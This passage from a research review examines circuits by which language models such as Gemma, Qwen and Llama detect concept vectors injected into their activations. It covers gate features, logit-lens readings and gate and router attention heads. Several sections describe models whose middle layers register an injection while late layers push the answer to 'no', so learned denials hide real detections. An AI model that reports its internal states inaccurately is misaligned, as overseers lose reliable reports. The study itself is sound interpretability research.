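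These tests don't show that the circuit compares the activations with their context. The wording of the prompt hardly changes from trial to trial, so a detector with a fixed baseline could detect the injections, although Lindsey considered that too simple. The circuit might respond to strong activity related to food whether or not food belongs in the conversation. One could test this by injecting "bread" into a conversation about baking and checking whether the gates are still suppressed. Measuring the gates on Singh and colleagues' obsessive prompts, which lead Gemma to report injections that didn't happen, would also be useful.

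The features also suggest an answer to Lindsey's question about training. The carriers respond to ordinary subjects and turns of phrase, and the gates respond to ordinary uses of "no". Gemma may detect injections with parts it learned for reading and writing text. If so, an anomaly detector would not need a separate purpose.

Post-training still seems to matter for how these parts work together. In Gemma's base model, the upside-down V is much weaker, and ablating or patching any single attention layer or MLP has no meaningful effect. Macar and colleagues conclude that post-training develops the gating mechanism. This is plausible, but they used transcoders trained on the post-trained model for both versions, and a poorer fit to the base model could make the pattern look weaker than it is. The ablations don't have this problem, but the base model's answers don't distinguish injected trials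 from controls, so an ablation had little effect to remove.

The researchers don't know how post-training produces the change. When they applied preference training to the base model, its detection rate rose to only 4.6 points above its false positive rate, compared with 38.2 points for Google's post-trained version.

### "Yes" in the middle layers, "no" in the answer

Researchers can also trace what happens between the injection and the answer with the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to the activations of an earlier layer. Lederman and Mahowald found that even when Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B deny an injected thought, the injection often greatly raises the odds of "yes" in their middle layers, and the late layers then lower them.

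The odds of "yes" can rise while "no" remains the likelier answer. If "yes" is a million times less likely than "no" on a control trial, a thousandfold increase in its odds still leaves it a thousand times less likely. The result shows that the injection has a large effect on the middle layers, but not that "yes" becomes the likelier answer there and is later reversed.

*Latent Introspection* provides more direct evidence because it reports the probability of "yes" itself. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the injection ended at layer 42, but signs of detection first appeared at about layer 48. The gap between injected and control trials was widest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% on injected trials. That probability dropped sharply in the last two or three of the 64 layers. Two larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B, showed a similar drop at the end.

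The logit lens may decode earlier layers inaccurately because it applies the model's final step, which is fitted to the last layer. Comparing injected trials with controls reduces this problem, since any distortion should affect both. Still, a high reading for "yes" in layer 60 doesn't show that the model was about to answer "yes".

*Latent Introspection* offers three untested explanations for the drop. Post-training may have taught the model not to claim unusual abilities. The original training text may contain few examples of an AI claiming to introspect. Or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model defaults to a cautious "no".

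Some results from other models support the first explanation. Macar and colleagues gave five models extra preference training on about 1,000 pairs of answers. The preferred answers said that the model has something that plays the role of an internal state, and the rejected answers denied it. At a strength of 2, all five got better at telling injected trials from controls. Training the models to sound tentative had no such effect, and training them to sound emotional mainly produced false positives. Learned denials therefore seem to hide some real detections.

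*Latent Introspection* calls Gemma's gates a plausible counterpart to the late drop in Qwen, but nobody has tested this. The match is loose, because Gemma's most important gate is less than three quarters of the way through the model, while Qwen's drop comes at the very end. Removing Gemma's refusal direction also greatly increases detection but leaves the gates' response to injections intact, so Gemma appears to have at least two separate mechanisms that suppress a "yes" answer.

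The damping may also be useful, because a model that reported every slight tendency toward "yes" would probably raise more false alarms. Gemma does raise a few more when its refusal direction is removed. A late push toward "no" could therefore be suppressing both real detections and false alarms.

### Gate heads and router heads

In September 2026, Zou and colleagues traced the mechanism in three smaller models without using transcoders. The models had to identify which of ten tokens carried the injection or answer "none". Information about the injection's location reaches the end of the prompt through attention, so they studied attention heads.

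The researchers trained a selection procedure to find the 32 attention heads in the middle layers that most affect whether the model names any position at all. These gate heads make up 3% to 4% of the heads in each model. The table shows what happened when the researchers replaced each gate head's output with its output from the opposite kind of trial.

| | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma-3-12B |
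|---|---|---|---|
| Injected trials answered "none" | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| The same, with gate heads reset to control values | 81.5% | 60.7% | 80.7% |
| Control trials answered with a position | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| The same, with gate heads set to injected values | 41.8% | 69.3% | 62.6% |

Resetting the gate heads makes the models answer "none" almost as often as on real control trials. Setting these heads to their injected values makes the models name a position much more often when nothing was injected. Random sets of 32 heads from the same layers have smaller effects.

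A later layer in each model contains one or two router heads that help determine which position the model names. They read from the token just after the altered one, so earlier layers must already have moved the information to that token. When the researchers redirected these heads' attention to a different position, Qwen named the new position 63% of the time and Llama 70%. Gemma did so only 36% of the time and still named the original position in 28% of trials.

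Zou and colleagues then combined the two interventions, taking the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' injection position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' injection position in only 3% to 5%. When the gate heads had their control values, giving the router heads injected values did little to restore the reports, so a model can have information about the injection's position and still answer "none".

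This agrees with the Gemma-3-27B results on the main point, that partly different components determine whether a model reports an injection and what it says about it. Attention is central in Zou and colleagues' study and hardly matters in Macar and colleagues', but differences between the experiments explain most of this apparent disagreement. Macar and colleagues injected at every token from the start of the trial, including the last, so an MLP there could respond to the vector directly. They also tested attention one head or one layer at a time, which could miss heads that matter only as a group, while Zou and colleagues changed 32 heads across several layers together.

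The word "gate" also means different things in the two studies. Gates in Gemma-3-27B are MLP features that promote "no" until an injection suppresses them. The gate heads in the other study are the attention heads that most affect whether the model reports a position, and nobody has shown that they act on features like Gemma's gates.

Zou and colleagues argue that their models don't have a generic anomaly detector, because the models named a position no more often with random vectors of the same length than on control trials. But this result doesn't rule out Lindsey's more specialized detector, which would respond only to certain directions and so miss most random vectors.

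### From Gemma to Claude

Nobody has published a comparable analysis of how Claude detects injections. The Gemma study, which Lindsey co-wrote, includes no experiments on Claude.

Several of Claude's results are consistent with a similar mechanism. Opus 4.1 responds to reversed concept vectors about as well as to ordinary ones, as it would if its "no" features also had an upside-down V. It mostly ignores random vectors, and its best injection layer is at about the same relative depth as Gemma's. Claude's base models don't distinguish injected trials from controls either. These similarities are only suggestive, because very different circuits could produce the same behavior.

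There are also reasons to expect differences between models. Opus 4.1 does best with abstract nouns and Gemma with concrete ones, so their evidence carriers probably respond to different concepts. Gemma also tends to report a thought with exclamations like "oh wow", and its interjection features may reflect this style more than introspection. In Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, detection peaks with injection much earlier in the model, which suggests that at least the circuit's location varies. Macar and colleagues warn that more capable or differently trained models may work in a qualitatively different way.

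It seems reasonable to expect Claude to have some default toward "no" that an injection has to overcome, since the evidence for this comes from several model families and two quite different methods. There is much less reason to expect the same division between a few gates and a very large number of carriers, which has been found only in Gemma-3-27B. The circuit may not explain other kinds of self-report, even in Gemma. The bias vector that greatly improves Gemma's detection of injected thoughts also reduces how often it recognizes that someone else wrote a reply attributed to it, from 36.3% to 16.1%.

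Anthropic could test the main prediction without training any transcoders. It would inject a concept into Opus 4.1 at the best layer, reset the later MLPs to their control values one at a time, and measure detection and forced naming after each change. If Claude works like Gemma, resetting one of these MLPs should reduce detection much more than resetting the others, while leaving most of the naming intact.
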